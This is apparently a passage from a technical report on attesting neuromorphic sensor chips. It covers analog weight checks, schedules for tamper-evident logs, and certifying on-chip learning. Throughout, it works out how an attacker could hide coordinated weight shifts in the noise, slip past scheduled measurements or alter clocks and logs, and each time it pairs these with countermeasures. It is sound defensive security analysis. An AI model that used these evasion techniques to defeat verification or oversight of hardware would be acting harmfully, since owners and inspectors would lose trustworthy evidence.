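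Some newer hash functions tolerate differences without correcting them. In *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*, Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021) built short hashes that let anyone check whether two inputs differ in fewer than $t$ places, even if an attacker chose the inputs. For analog weights, the total size of the differences is more useful than their number. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) addresses total size, but its protection against attackers covers errors in only one direction, and it leaves a version for squared differences to future work. With these hashes, an inspector would not need to carry the full list of reference values. The benefit is modest, because a list of a few megabytes fits easily on a reader and any change below the threshold would still pass.

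### Hashing a digital master copy

The device can avoid the problem of drifting and varying readings for part of the chain by keeping the certified weights as a digital file in flash memory. The root of trust hashes the file exactly as it would on a digital chip, then programs the analog cells from it. If the cells drift too far, it reprograms them.

Reprogramming resistive memory is feasible. If each pulse lasts 2.5 microseconds, as in the training experiments by Falcone and colleagues, programming a million cells one at a time takes 3.7 minutes with 89 pulses per cell, or about half a minute with 11, plus the time for the readings in between. Dong and colleagues warn that resistive memory is slow to write and survives a limited number of writes, but neither limit would matter much with one rewrite a year.

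As with a boot check on such a file, a matching hash does not show what the cells contain. Reprogramming the cells during a visit would remove any changes and make them easier to check, because IBM's formula gives a random drift of 0.41 µS one second after programming, compared with 1.14 µS after a year. But it would also destroy the evidence of any tampering, so the inspector should read and store the old values first.

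Reprogramming the chip from the certified file erases anything it has learned, as reloading SRAM at a restart does, so a master copy works only for weights that stay fixed.

### Comparing readings statistically

The verifier must compare the analog readings with their expected values and decide whether the differences look like noise. It first corrects for temperature and average drift. It can then test each cell separately to catch large changes, and sum the squared differences over many cells to catch moderate changes spread over a large area.

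A test on single cells must be lenient, because a large array contains some extreme values by chance. If the verifier rejects any cell more than 6 standard deviations from its expected value, a sound array of a million cells fails about 0.2% of the time. Inspecting a whole fleet makes false alarms more frequent. For the resistive cells, 6 standard deviations is 7 µS, or 8.6% of the usable range.

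A verifier should also be suspicious of readings with too little error. If someone reprogrammed 1,024 resistive cells the day before the inspection, the cells' random errors would be smaller than a year of drift should have produced. By IBM's formulas, the total squared error would be about 38% below the expected value, whereas chance alone causes variations of around 4%. An attacker who knows this could add random errors to imitate age, but many would not think of it.

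### A coordinated shift can hide in the noise

A basic weakness of the sum of squares is that it treats all errors alike, even though a neuron's output depends on how they add up. The following calculation is original to this report.

Take a neuron with 1,024 inputs, each of size 1, and suppose that each weight reading has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Random errors partly cancel, so the output has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1024}\,\sigma = 32\sigma$. Now an attacker shifts every weight by $0.2\sigma$ in whichever direction raises the output for one chosen input. These shifts do not cancel. The output moves by

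$$1024 \times 0.2\sigma = 204.8\sigma$$

which is 6.4 times its normal noise.

The verifier adds up the 1,024 squared errors. Without an attack, the expected total is $1024\sigma^2$. For normally distributed errors, the standard deviation of this total is

$$\sqrt{2 \times 1024}\,\sigma^2 \approx 45\sigma^2$$

The attack adds $1024 \times (0.2\sigma)^2 \approx 41\sigma^2$ to the total, a rise of 4%. This is less than one standard deviation, so an unaltered neuron would often give a higher total by chance.

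More generally, if the verifier tolerates a total that is $z$ standard deviations too high, an attack on $N$ weights can move the output by

$$\sqrt{z}\,(2N)^{1/4}$$

times its normal noise before the expected total reaches that limit. At 3 standard deviations, that is almost 12 times the noise for 1,024 inputs. Neurons with more inputs are more exposed, although the effect grows slowly, doubling only when the number of inputs rises sixteenfold.

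The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a known standard deviation, that the corrections for drift and temperature are accurate, and that the attacker can shift weights this precisely. On the resistive cells, $0.2\sigma$ is 0.23 µS. Falcone and colleagues programmed cells more precisely than that, and later random drift would not remove the average shift.

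It also assumes that the verifier does not know which input the attacker chose. If all the shifts were upward, the verifier could detect them by adding up the signed errors, because that sum would also move by 6.4 standard deviations. An attacker can avoid this by raising some weights and lowering others. In a spiking network, where an input either spikes or does not, suppose 512 of the 1,024 inputs spike in the chosen pattern. The attacker raises their weights by $0.2\sigma$ and lowers the other 512 by the same amount. The signed errors now add up to zero, yet the output for that pattern still moves by 4.5 times its noise. There are far too many possible patterns for the verifier to test them all.

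Reducing $\sigma$ shrinks the shift that an attacker can hide. The verifier could compare each cell with its reading from the previous visit instead of the original target, which would remove the random drift that occurred before then. If only read noise remained, $\sigma$ for the resistive cells would fall to about a third. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the published figures describe how a group of cells spreads out, not how much an individual cell moves between its first and second year. The comparison also works only if the chip was sound at the previous visit.

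### Watermark columns and HTcatcher

Two proposals build checks into resistive neuromorphic hardware. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) adds two columns of cells that hold a known pattern instead of network weights. While the network runs, a circuit checks that these columns produce the expected currents. The columns imitate normal ones so that an attacker cannot easily find them. The design also uses a secret key to scramble which input goes to which row.

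In simulations of an array with 256 rows and 128 columns, the mechanisms increased delay by 5.5% and power by 9.8%. The simulations used preset weights rather than those of a trained network. Rahman and Burleson leave variations in temperature, voltage and manufacturing to future work. A year of drift could also change the expected currents.

The columns are meant to prove who owns the design, so they are weak evidence about the other weights. Like the digital watermarks described earlier, they don't reveal edits made elsewhere. An attacker who changed 20 random cells in an array of this size would miss both columns about 73% of the time, and one who knew where the columns were would always avoid them.

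Such columns could be more useful for measuring drift and temperature effects. Their 512 cells would have known values and would have been through the same year of conditions as the network weights. If those cells behaved like the resistive ones above, their average would give the common drift to within about 0.05 µS. The verifier could then correct the other readings without a laboratory drift curve, though it would need reference cells at several levels if drift or temperature affected high and low conductances differently.

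*HTcatcher* (2020) looks for hardware Trojans and backdoors in neuromorphic systems with resistive synapses. It checks features of the system's data and its finite state machine, which describes the system's possible states and how it moves between them. A pseudo-random matrix compresses the features, cutting memory use by 25% to 50%. The paper reports that the method accurately identifies malicious modifications. To use it for attestation, a certifier would need to know how small a weight change it can detect on cells that have drifted for a year.

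### Repeated behavior tests

An inspector can also run known inputs through the network and compare the outputs with those recorded at certification. TrustSeed's exact hash of the output would fail on analog hardware for the same reason a hash of the weights would, so this test needs a tolerance too. Repeating each input averages out some of the read noise but leaves the random drift, which is the same in every repetition.

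Random test inputs detect the attack no better than reading the weights does. If each of the 1,024 inputs in the example is set to +1 or −1 at random, the attacker's shifts mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about $6.4\sigma$, a fifth of its normal noise. Detecting the attack would take many different tests, and the verifier would still not know which input the attacker had chosen.

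Tests with realistic inputs are more promising. An attacker who wants the viaduct sensor to ignore cracks has to change its response to the sound of cracking. If the inspector plays recordings of real cracks, the output may differ from the original response by several times its noise, which is easy to see. The recordings should come from many cracks, and the inspector should keep some secret so that nobody can tune an attack to pass. These tests would still miss a backdoor that responds only to an unusual sound.

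The two approaches work well together because reading the cells limits how much anyone can have changed overall, and the recordings check the behavior that matters most to the railway.

### Recalibration changes certified settings

Analog chips often need digital corrections to keep working, and these change settings that a certificate might otherwise list as fixed. In a simulation in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019), an image classifier's accuracy fell to chance in about 1,000 seconds without correction. Rescaling the outputs can compensate for much of the drift.

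Brazzini and colleagues combined two corrections for floating-gate cells. They adjusted the voltage used to read the cells, which compensates for the average drift. They also recalibrated the network's batch normalization, a step that rescales each neuron's output using a stored mean and variance. To recalibrate, the chip runs sample inputs, measures the new mean and variance, and replaces the stored values. In simulations based on the measured cells, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 59.6% after 60 days with recalibration alone, and to 91.4% with both corrections. The accuracy of a larger network on a harder task fell from 82.1% to 45.9% with recalibration alone, and to 78.3% with both.

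A certificate that fixed the mean and variance would therefore fail a properly maintained chip. Leaving them free would be dangerous. Batch normalization subtracts the mean $\mu$ from a neuron's output $x$ and divides by the square root of the variance $v$:

$$y = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Ignoring later scaling, an output of 5 with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4 gives a result of 1. If someone changes the stored mean to 6, the result becomes −0.5, and the neuron that should signal a crack may stay inactive even though every analog cell still matches its certified state. Changing a neuron's firing threshold could have the same effect in a spiking network.

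The VeRA+ method of Dong and colleagues is easier to certify because the device computes no new settings. The developers train several sets of correction vectors in advance, each for cells of a certain age, and a timer selects the right one. In simulation, an image classifier that started at 68.8% accuracy fell to 9.1% after ten years of drift, but the corrections restored it to 66.9%. The certificate can list a hash for each set and the period in which the device may use it. The timer also needs protection, because setting it forward would apply a correction for ten-year-old cells to new ones.

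For recalibrated batch normalization, the certificate has to cover the procedure instead of the resulting values. It should fix the recalibration code and the sample inputs, and set limits for the mean, the variance and the reading voltage. The sample inputs need the same protection as the weights, since someone who replaced them could make the certified code calculate harmful settings. During a visit, the inspector can read the analog cells, rerun the recalibration with the certified samples, and check that the new values are close to the stored ones. They will not match exactly, because the cells are still noisy.

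## Logging the chip's state between service visits

An annual inspection can't reveal a network that an attacker loaded in March and removed in August, so the sensor has to record evidence of its state between visits. Researchers have built hardware for small microcontrollers that measures memory on a schedule or records when it last changed. Cryptographers have designed logs that an intruder cannot rewrite afterwards. A limited search found none of this on a neuromorphic chip, so the schedules, storage figures and event list below are untested extrapolations.

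### Measuring on a schedule

Carpent and colleagues designed ERASMUS for devices that run unattended. A timer starts the protected measuring code at a set interval, $T_M$. The code stores the record described earlier, with the time, the hash of the memory and a MAC over both. The verifier collects the records at a longer interval, $T_C$. On the viaduct, $T_M$ could be a day and $T_C$ a year.

The device keeps the records in a circular buffer, a block of memory with $n$ slots in which new records eventually replace the oldest. A record from time $t$ goes into slot

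$$i = \lfloor t/T_M \rfloor \bmod n$$

With daily records and 365 slots, the record from day 40 goes into slot 40, and so does the record from day 405. The code calculates the slot from the clock, so it needs no stored pointer that malware could change. The verifier has to return before the buffer starts to overwrite uncollected records:

$$T_C \le n\,T_M$$

The buffer can be in ordinary, unprotected memory. Malware can delete, reorder or damage the records there, but it can't forge one without the key $K$, which only the measuring code can read. The verifier knows when the device should have taken each measurement, so it will notice a gap, and Carpent and colleagues treat a gap as evidence of malware. Collecting the records requires no cryptography on the device and took 0.015 milliseconds on their 1 GHz board.

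### Storage, energy and the chance of detection

A record with an 8-byte time, a 32-byte hash and a 32-byte MAC takes up 72 bytes. If someone alters the chip for a period $d$, at a time unrelated to the schedule, a measurement falls within that period with probability $d/T_M$, or with certainty if $d$ is at least $T_M$. For a change that lasts six hours, this gives:

| Interval between records | Storage per year | Chance of catching a six-hour change |
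|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.7 KB | 4% |
| One day | 26 KB | 25% |
| Six hours | 105 KB | 100% |
| One hour | 631 KB | 100% |

If the chip's state is recorded once a day, a change that lasts six hours has a 75% chance of falling between records. If an attacker makes such a change on ten different days, the chance that the records miss all ten is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. A network that stayed on the chip from March to August would appear in about 150 daily records.

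The log needs little storage, so the time and energy needed for hashing usually determine the schedule. The 8 MHz microcontroller takes 37 minutes to hash the AKD1500's weights. At 5 milliwatts, hashing them weekly would use about a quarter of a 200 mAh coin cell in a year, and hashing them hourly would occupy the processor more than half the time. Hashing 1 KB of learning settings every hour would use less than 2% of the cell in a year.

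The settings need frequent checks because a brief change can have a lasting effect. Suppose someone multiplies the learning rate by a hundred for one hour and then restores it. The weights could move as far in that hour as they normally would in four days. A daily record of the settings would have only about a 4% chance of catching the change.

A late visit also loses evidence. If the inspector comes after 400 days and the buffer has 365 slots, new records have replaced those from the first 35 days. An attacker who knows that visits often run late could attack just after a visit. Doubling the buffer to hold two years of daily records takes only 53 KB, so there is little reason to limit it to one year.

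### Irregular intervals

Malware that knows a fixed schedule can leave before each measurement and return afterwards. To prevent this, Carpent and colleagues suggest calculating each interval from the secret key and the time of the last measurement:

$$T_M^{\text{next}} = \bigl(\mathrm{CSPRNG}_K(t_i) \bmod (U - L)\bigr) + L$$

A CSPRNG is a cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator, whose output nobody can predict without the key. $L$ and $U$ are the shortest and longest intervals allowed. Software must not be able to read the timer, or malware could see when the next measurement is due. A verifier with the same key can recompute the schedule and check that no record is missing. The device also has to number its records, because the slot formula assumes a fixed interval.

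With intervals between 12 and 36 hours, the average is still one record a day, and a six-hour change at a random time still has a 25% chance of detection. However, malware may detect when a measurement interrupts it, and someone with a probe may see the power consumption rise. Either could then make a change lasting less than 12 hours without being detected. A better schedule has no minimum interval. For example, the device could use the key to decide every minute whether to measure, with a probability of 1 in 1,440. It would measure once a day on average, and a six-hour change would have a 22% chance of detection no matter when it began.

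A sensor that stops its network to measure its own state while a heavy train crosses could miss the sound of a crack. Carpent and colleagues propose lenient scheduling, which lets the device postpone an interrupted measurement to the end of a window of $w \times T_M$, with $w$ at least 1. But malware could interrupt every measurement, or falsely claim that something else did. The certificate should therefore limit how often the device may postpone, and the device should log each postponement with its reason.

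### A fresh measurement at collection

If the chip records its state daily, the newest record is 12 hours old on average when the inspector arrives. ERASMUS+OD, a variant by Carpent and colleagues, adds a measurement on demand. The verifier sends a request with the current time, the number of stored records to return, and a MAC over the time. The device checks that the request is recent and genuine, measures its memory, and returns the new record along with the old ones.

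The device has to authenticate the measurement request. Otherwise, anyone with a suitable cable could drain the battery by requesting one measurement after another. Only the device's clock shows that the new record is fresh, so if the clock may have failed, the MAC should also cover a nonce from the inspector.

### Hardware that detects every write

Periodic measurements always leave gaps. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, because the state may change between a check and the moment when somebody relies on it. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, calculate how much processor time it would take to close the gaps by measuring more often. Suppose malware needs a million processor cycles to enter, do its work and erase itself. To catch it, the device could run its normal program for at most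 a million cycles between measurements. Each measurement of 4 KB takes 3.6 million cycles on their microcontroller, so the device would spend almost 80% of its time measuring.

RATA is a small circuit that monitors the signals between the processor and its memory. When the processor or the DMA controller writes to program memory, the circuit records the write in a location called the latest modification time (LMT). Software can read the LMT, but trying to write to it resets the device. The LMT is part of the measured memory, so the MAC covers it and compromised software can't report a false value.

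One version, $\text{RATA}_A$, stores the time of the latest write in the LMT, using a clock that software cannot set. In September, the inspector compares the LMT with the date of the last authorized change. If an attacker altered the program in March and restored it in August, the LMT contains the August date, even though the program again matches its reference value.

De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues point out in *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) that small devices usually lack a real-time clock. A second version, $\text{RATA}_B$, therefore uses the verifier's challenges instead. If the program has changed since the last attestation, the circuit copies the new challenge into the LMT. Otherwise, it leaves the LMT unchanged. Suppose the inspector sent challenge 1001 at installation and sends 1002 a year later. If the LMT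 still contains 1001, nobody has written to program memory between the two challenges. If it contains 1002, somebody has, but the inspector can't tell when.

For $\text{RATA}_B$ to work, the device must accept challenges only from the real verifier. Otherwise, an attacker could change the program and then resend challenge 1001 to restore the old value in the LMT. The device prevents this by checking a MAC on each challenge and rejecting any that is not higher than the last one, which it keeps in permanent memory that ordinary software can't change.

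$\text{RATA}_A$ and the attestation system beneath it add 1.4% to the unmodified microcontroller's registers and look-up tables. $\text{RATA}_B$ adds 4.8% to the registers and 3.8% to the look-up tables. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon used a model checker, a program that tests every possible state of a design, to verify that both circuits follow their rules. RATA can also shorten checks, because a device whose LMT has not changed needs to measure only the LMT. For 8 KB of program memory at 8 MHz, such a check takes 50 milliseconds instead of about a second.

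Attestation that takes a short time for any memory size suits a chip with megabytes of weights. However, RATA's circuit detects only writes that use the normal memory signals. It would miss a failed memory cell, a bit flipped by an injected fault, or drift in an analog weight, so the device still needs an occasional full hash. RATA also treats every restart as a possible modification, because someone who reprograms the memory through a cable has to restart the device. A brief power failure in November would therefore prevent $\text{RATA}_B$ from showing that the program stayed the same all year.

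The LMT records only the latest write, so the August restoration overwrites the record of the March attack. Adding the LMT to every ERASMUS record would solve this. If the LMT is the same in Monday's and Tuesday's records, nothing has written to the protected memory in between, and if it has changed, the inspector knows which day to look at. A six-hour change between two daily records would then be as visible as one that lasted for months. The combination needs $\text{RATA}_A$'s clock or a protected counter, because no verifier is present to send challenges.

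### "Last modified" on a chip that learns

RATA monitors program memory but not data memory, because malware on these microcontrollers can't run from data memory. A neuromorphic chip's weights are data, but they determine what the chip does. If the circuit monitored weights that change through learning, the LMT would be useless, because it could change at the end of any learning epoch, which lasts two time steps in the sample certificate.

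The most direct remedy is to keep a separate LMT for each group of items on the certificate. The learning rule, connectivity, neuron settings and fixed weights should not change after start-up, so any later write to them is suspicious. On Akida, where only the last layer learns, this check would cover most of the network.

For weights that learning may change, the circuit could track where each write came from. On Loihi, dedicated learning hardware applies the rule, so the circuit could ignore that hardware's writes and record only those from a processor or an external interface. If someone overwrote a learned weight through the host connection, the LMT would show it, even if the new value was within the certified bounds. This is harder on BrainScaleS-2, where the learning rule is a program, because the circuit would have to check which instructions made the write. RATA's underlying attestation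 system already does a similar check to allow only the measuring code to read the secret key.

Data poisoning would escape this check, because it works through permitted learning. RATA's circuit monitors a microcontroller's own memory, so it would not detect writes inside a separate neuromorphic chip. A designer who can't modify that chip could have the secure part of the host count the write commands the host sends over SPI, but the count would miss commands from someone who connects directly to the chip's pins.

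### Making the log tamper-evident

A missing ERASMUS record is obvious because the verifier knows the schedule. Events such as a change to the learning rule have no schedule, so an attacker could delete their log entries without leaving a gap. If the key $K$ is fixed, anyone who opens the chip and extracts it can also forge a whole year of records, each with the certified hash and a valid MAC.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solve both problems by linking the entries and changing the key after each one. Without the encryption that they also apply to the entries, the device calculates

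$$Y_j = H(Y_{j-1} \,\|\, D_j), \qquad Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

where $D_j$ is the content of entry $j$, $Y_j$ is a hash that depends on every entry so far, $Z_j$ is the tag the device stores with the entry, and $A_j$ is the current key. Once it has calculated $A_{j+1}$, the device erases $A_j$. The verifier knows the starting key $A_0$ and can recompute all the others.

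The $Y$ values form a hash chain. If someone deletes or alters entry 40, every later $Y$ changes and the tags no longer match. The key sequence protects old entries because nobody can run a hash function backwards. An attacker who takes over the device after entry 183 finds $A_{184}$ in its memory and can calculate all later keys, but no earlier ones.

This property is called forward security. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, defined it for audit logs and proposed numbering the entries. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, a thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, treats security after a key theft as an absolute requirement for computers that operate on their own. The extra protection need not make a chained record longer than 72 bytes, the total for a time, a hash and a tag, because the verifier can recompute the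 $Y$ values.

The log needs a starting key that the verifier can trust. Schneier and Kelsey describe an offline version in which a courier carries the set-up messages on diskettes. The inspector could do the same on the viaduct. The device generates $A_0$ at random, encrypts it with the laboratory's public key, and transfers the encrypted key to the inspector. It erases $A_0$ as soon as it has calculated the next key. At the following visit, it writes a closing entry, erases the last key and starts a new log with a new $A_0$.

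The inspector's reader should not hold $A_0$, because a thief could use it to forge entries. The reader could take the log to the laboratory to be checked, but the inspector would then leave the site without a verdict. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates creating entries from verifying them, so that anyone can check the log with public keys. Signatures take more space than MACs. Daily records with 64-byte Ed25519 signatures would take 38 KB a year, and those with post-quantum ML-DSA-87 signatures would take 1.7 MB.

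### Deleting the end of the log

A hash chain alone doesn't reveal truncation, the removal of the most recent entries. Suppose entry 180 records that somebody opened the sensor's case, and an attacker gains control after entry 183. If the attacker deletes entries 180 to 183, entries 0 to 179 still form a valid log. The attacker can then pretend that a fault stopped the device from logging.

The closing entry exposes this. When the inspector requests it, the device must tag it with the key that follows the last entry in the log, which here would be $A_{180}$. The attacker's oldest key is $A_{184}$, so the closing tag fails verification. A monotonic counter, like the one that prevents rollback, provides a second check. If the protected counter has reached 184 and the log contains 180 entries, four are missing.

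The current key must also be stored inside the processor. If the device kept it in external flash, someone could copy the whole flash chip in March, return in August, and use the copied key to rewrite every log entry since March. The counter would not prevent this as long as the new log had the right number of entries.

Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can reveal that log entries were deleted but can't prevent the deletion, and that preventing it requires hardware that writes permanently, such as a paper printer. Writes to the one-time fuses that store a rollback counter are also permanent, so a designer could reserve a few fuses to record the most serious events, such as the first time someone opens the case.

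Entries written after a takeover are also worthless, because the attacker has the current key and can keep adding a normal-looking record every day. Schneier and Kelsey warn that an attacker could even log a fake attack hours after the real one to mislead investigators about when it happened. The device therefore needs to detect and log the intrusion before the attacker gains control. A switch on the case could trigger an entry while someone is still removing the screws.

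Sensors on the same viaduct could protect one another's logs if a cable connected them. Schneier and Kelsey describe a scheme in which each device regularly copies the latest $Y$ value from another device's log into its own. To rewrite one log, an attacker would also have to rewrite the logs that contain copies of its old $Y$ values.

### Power loss

A dead battery can leave the same gap in the log as deleted records. To help distinguish them, the device should log low voltage while it still has enough energy to write, and log the next start-up with a boot number from a protected counter. A gap between these two entries is probably harmless, though an attacker could produce the same pattern by draining the battery first. A gap without these entries is more suspicious.

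If the power fails after the device has written an entry but before it has changed the key, the old key is still in memory at the next start. The device could keep track of which key is current by writing the new key to a second location, marking it as valid and only then erasing the old one. After a restart, the root of trust checks which key is valid and finishes any step that the failure interrupted.

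Schneier and Kelsey assume that the device keeps the key in short-term memory and can erase it completely. A sensor that must continue its log after a power failure needs the key in permanent memory, where it is harder to erase reliably. Many flash memories write new data elsewhere and leave the old copy intact for a while. A designer should therefore use memory that overwrites data in place, or a small battery-backed register.

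### Clock failure

If software can set the device's clock, malware can hide an infection from the log. Suppose malware arrives at 11:00, and the device takes a measurement at noon that would reveal it. The malware deletes that record, sets the clock back to 11:00 and leaves. An hour later, the device takes another noon measurement, this time of clean memory. The malware then returns and corrects the clock. To prevent this, Carpent and colleagues use a 64-bit register that counts processor cycles and has no connection through which software could write to it. At 8 MHz, the register would take more than 70,000 years to overflow.

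Without a backup battery, such a register resets to zero when the power fails, and the device would then reuse old times and overwrite old slots. Combining the boot number with the time since start-up keeps the records in order, but it doesn't record how long the device was off. The inspector can calculate the total, so if 365 days have passed and the log covers 323 days of running time, the device was off for 42 days. If it restarted several times, the inspector can't tell how long it was off before each restart.

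An attacker with physical access can also interfere with the signal that drives the clock. Stopping this signal for six hours also stops the measurement timer, and the attacker can use that time to run another network on the neural cores from a separate host. The device's clock will then be six hours slow at the next visit, unless the attacker makes up the lost time by driving it 1% too fast for 25 days. An uncorrected gap is easy to detect, since a quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by only about ten minutes a year.

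A second source of time would help reveal clock errors. For example, the device could add a temperature reading to each hourly record. If its clock lost six hours, the coldest part of the night would suddenly appear six hours earlier in the log and then slowly return to its usual time. The inspector could compare the log with local weather records.

### Events worth logging

Regular measurements show the chip's state at certain times, while event entries can show what changed it. The list below covers changes that matter on a neuromorphic chip.

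| Event | What to record | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Boot number, firmware hash, cause of the reset | Unexpected restarts or altered firmware |
| Configuration loaded | Certificate version, network hashes, source | An uncertified or outdated network |
| Plasticity switched on or off | Layer, new setting, code responsible | Learning where none is allowed, or a sensor that has stopped adapting |
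| Learning settings written | Hashes before and after | A rule that somebody changed and later restored |
| Learned weights saved or reloaded | Hash, save counter | Old weights put back in place of newer ones |
| Weights at the edge of their bounds | Layer, number of weights | Poisoned inputs or a faulty microphone |
| Analog weights recalibrated | New correction values | Corrections that distort the output |
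| Measurement postponed or aborted | Reason, duration | Malware avoiding a measurement |
| Debug port or second host interface active | Which interface, duration | Someone connected to the chip |
| Case opened, voltage low or clock changed | Sensor reading | Physical interference or a failing battery |

The root of trust has to detect these events itself, because compromised firmware would not report its own changes. Some are easy to detect. For instance, if all configuration commands pass through the secure part of the host, that part can log every write to the learning settings before forwarding it. Detecting others requires extra hardware, such as a switch on the case.

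Events need a separate buffer from the scheduled records. Otherwise, an attacker could switch plasticity on and off thousands of times until the new entries overwrote the record of the break-in. The device can limit this by combining repeated events into a single entry with a count, and by keeping the first event of each type until the next visit. Combining entries also saves space. At 80 bytes per entry, logging every one of the roughly 31,500 weight saves the *EdgeSpike* nodes make a year would take 2.5 MB, while one summary a day would take 29 KB.

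For weights that change through learning, the device can log the values as well as a hash. Daily copies of the 512 such weights in the sample certificate take up 187 KB a year. They let the inspector see how each weight changed and the day of any sudden jump. The next section explains how a verifier could recompute the learning from logged inputs.

### Weight snapshots on data-center chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a similar log for a very different purpose, which is to let governments check whether companies or other countries have broken agreed rules on training large AI models. The proposal covers specialized data-center chips, and Shavit presents it as a high-level design with open problems.

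The chip's firmware would pause the chip at random moments and copy whatever part of the model's weights is in the chip's memory to storage that the owner controls. It would also hash the copy and keep the hash in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to. Months later, an inspector would read the hash and ask the owner for the matching weights, along with records of the training that produced them. The timing has to be random because the owner could otherwise put false weights in memory just before each copy.

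The same division of storage could suit a neuromorphic sensor whose learned weights are too large for protected memory. Ordinary flash could hold the full copies, while the root of trust kept only their hashes, about 12 KB for a year of daily snapshots. An attacker could destroy the copies but could not replace them with different weights. Locating the weights in memory, one of Shavit's open problems, would also be easier. A neuromorphic chip's certificate can specify their location, whereas a data-center chip can hold them anywhere in memory, so its firmware has to find them.

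Shavit's snapshot schedule would not work for a single sensor. In the example calculations, each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days. That is enough to detect a large training run, which uses many chips for weeks, because an inspector needs to catch only one of them. At that rate, a sensor would have a 2.5% chance of recording a change that lasted six hours.

Shavit also assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's built-in protections. The proposal therefore relies on inspectors to check the chips for damage, aided by tamper-evident packaging. An owner might also run firmware without logging and install the approved version just before an inspection. To counter this, Shavit proposes that the chip attest remotely, at an earlier date, that it has the right firmware. An offline sensor can't do that, but its start-up log entries include the firmware hash.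 A forward-secure log kept from one visit to the next would therefore show when the firmware changed, unless the attacker had already taken control of the logging code.

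## Certifying weights that are allowed to learn

Once a chip learns anything, the hash of its learned weights no longer matches the one in the certificate, so the certificate has to describe which changes are acceptable. The certifier has five ways to do this and can combine them.

| Choice | What a pass shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid learning in service | Every weight is the certified one | The network can't adapt between visits |
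| Freeze most of the network | Everything outside the learned part is as certified | The learned part still needs a check of its own |
| Limit each weight and the total change | No weight has moved further than the certifier allowed | Tight limits prevent learning, and loose ones permit harm |
| Log the inputs and replay the learning | The certified rule turned the logged inputs into these weights | Storage, and arithmetic that a verifier can repeat exactly |
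| Accept any result of the certified rule that passes a behavior test | The network handled the test inputs well enough | Faults outside the test go unnoticed |

Researchers have run partly frozen networks on Intel's neuromorphic chips and tested replay on conventional networks. The limits, log sizes and consistency checks worked out below are untested.

### Forbidding learning

A chip that doesn't learn is the easiest to certify, because every weight has a reference value, but its network can't adapt to changes in its surroundings. In the *EdgeSpike* preprint, nodes with learning switched off lost 1.4 percentage points more accuracy over the seasons than nodes that kept adapting.

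The railway could recover some of that loss by moving the learning to the laboratory. The sensor would store recordings, the laboratory would train a new version of the network on them, and the inspector would install it with a new certificate at the next visit. The network would lag up to a year behind conditions on the viaduct, but engineers could test it before anyone relied on it.

If only a switch prevents learning, a single changed bit can start it again. On Loihi, the certifier can also set every coefficient of the learning rule to zero, so that turning learning on has no effect.

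### Freezing most of the network

Stewart and colleagues trained a network in a simulation of the first Loihi and then moved it to the chip, where only the final layer kept learning. The network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons each and five output neurons. The 2,560 weights leading to the outputs could change, while the 262,144 between the hidden layers stayed fixed. An inspector could check the fixed weights against a hash, and any mismatch would point to a fault or tampering, regardless of what the chip had learned.

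Researchers tuned the starting weights and the learning rule together so that a chip could learn a new class from one example. A rule tuned for one set of weights may work badly with another, which is another reason to cover the weights and the rule with a single signature.

A chip can fail badly even if only a few of its weights learn. In the sample certificate, only 512 of 8,704 weights (about 6%) learn, but they connect directly to the outputs. If the 128 weights leading to the crack neuron fall far enough, the sensor will never report a crack, even if all the other weights are as certified.

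### Learning that writes each weight once

The Loihi 2 system that Hajizada and colleagues built is unusually easy to certify because each stored pattern doesn't change after the chip writes it. Their full learning rule keeps adjusting its patterns, but software limitations currently restrict the on-chip version to writing each one once.

The benchmark network has 300 slots for patterns, each with 1,280 eight-bit weights. For each slot it fills, the device could log the slot number, the time, the label, a hash of the pattern and a MAC. At about 80 bytes per entry, a log of all 300 slots would take 24 KB. Most inputs need no entry. An emulation of the deployed network stored an average of 168 patterns in a test with 2,400 inputs, and 1,302 in a test with about 60,000.

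The log doesn't need a copy of the input either, because the stored pattern is the input, rounded to whole numbers. A verifier can therefore check from the final weights whether the rule should have stored each pattern. The chip stores a new pattern only when the input resembles none of the earlier patterns or when the chip has recognized it wrongly. Suppose the pattern in slot 57 is labeled "traffic", and the closest earlier pattern, in slot 12, is also labeled "traffic" and has a similarity of 0.9 to it. The chip would have recognized that input correctly, so the certified rule would not have filled slot 57.

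Comparing every pair of 300 patterns takes about 57 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in less than a second. The verifier has to choose a winner the same way the chip does, including how it handles ties. In one published set-up, each time step covers a similarity range of 0.024, and patterns that fire in the same step vote on the label.

The length of each pattern provides another check, because the system scales its inputs so that the squares of a pattern's weights add up to about $128^2$, or 16,384. Changing one weight from 5, a typical non-zero value, to 127 would almost double that sum.

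An attacker who knows these rules can still invent a pattern that obeys them. For example, the sound of a crack labeled "traffic" would pass, because the chip would have classified it as "crack" and then stored the pattern as a correction. The log entry helps only if the root of trust writes it when the input arrives and records where the label came from.

Writing each pattern only once takes more memory but loses little accuracy. With the same similarity threshold and one video clip per class, an emulated write-once network needed 242 patterns to reach 56.9% accuracy, while the original algorithm, which keeps adjusting its patterns, needed 127 to reach 57.0%. A simulated version of the original algorithm with 8-bit weights reached only 51.4%, because many of its later adjustments were too small for an 8-bit weight to store. The write-once network, which is easier to verify, also used 8-bit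 weights and was more accurate on this task.

### Limits on change

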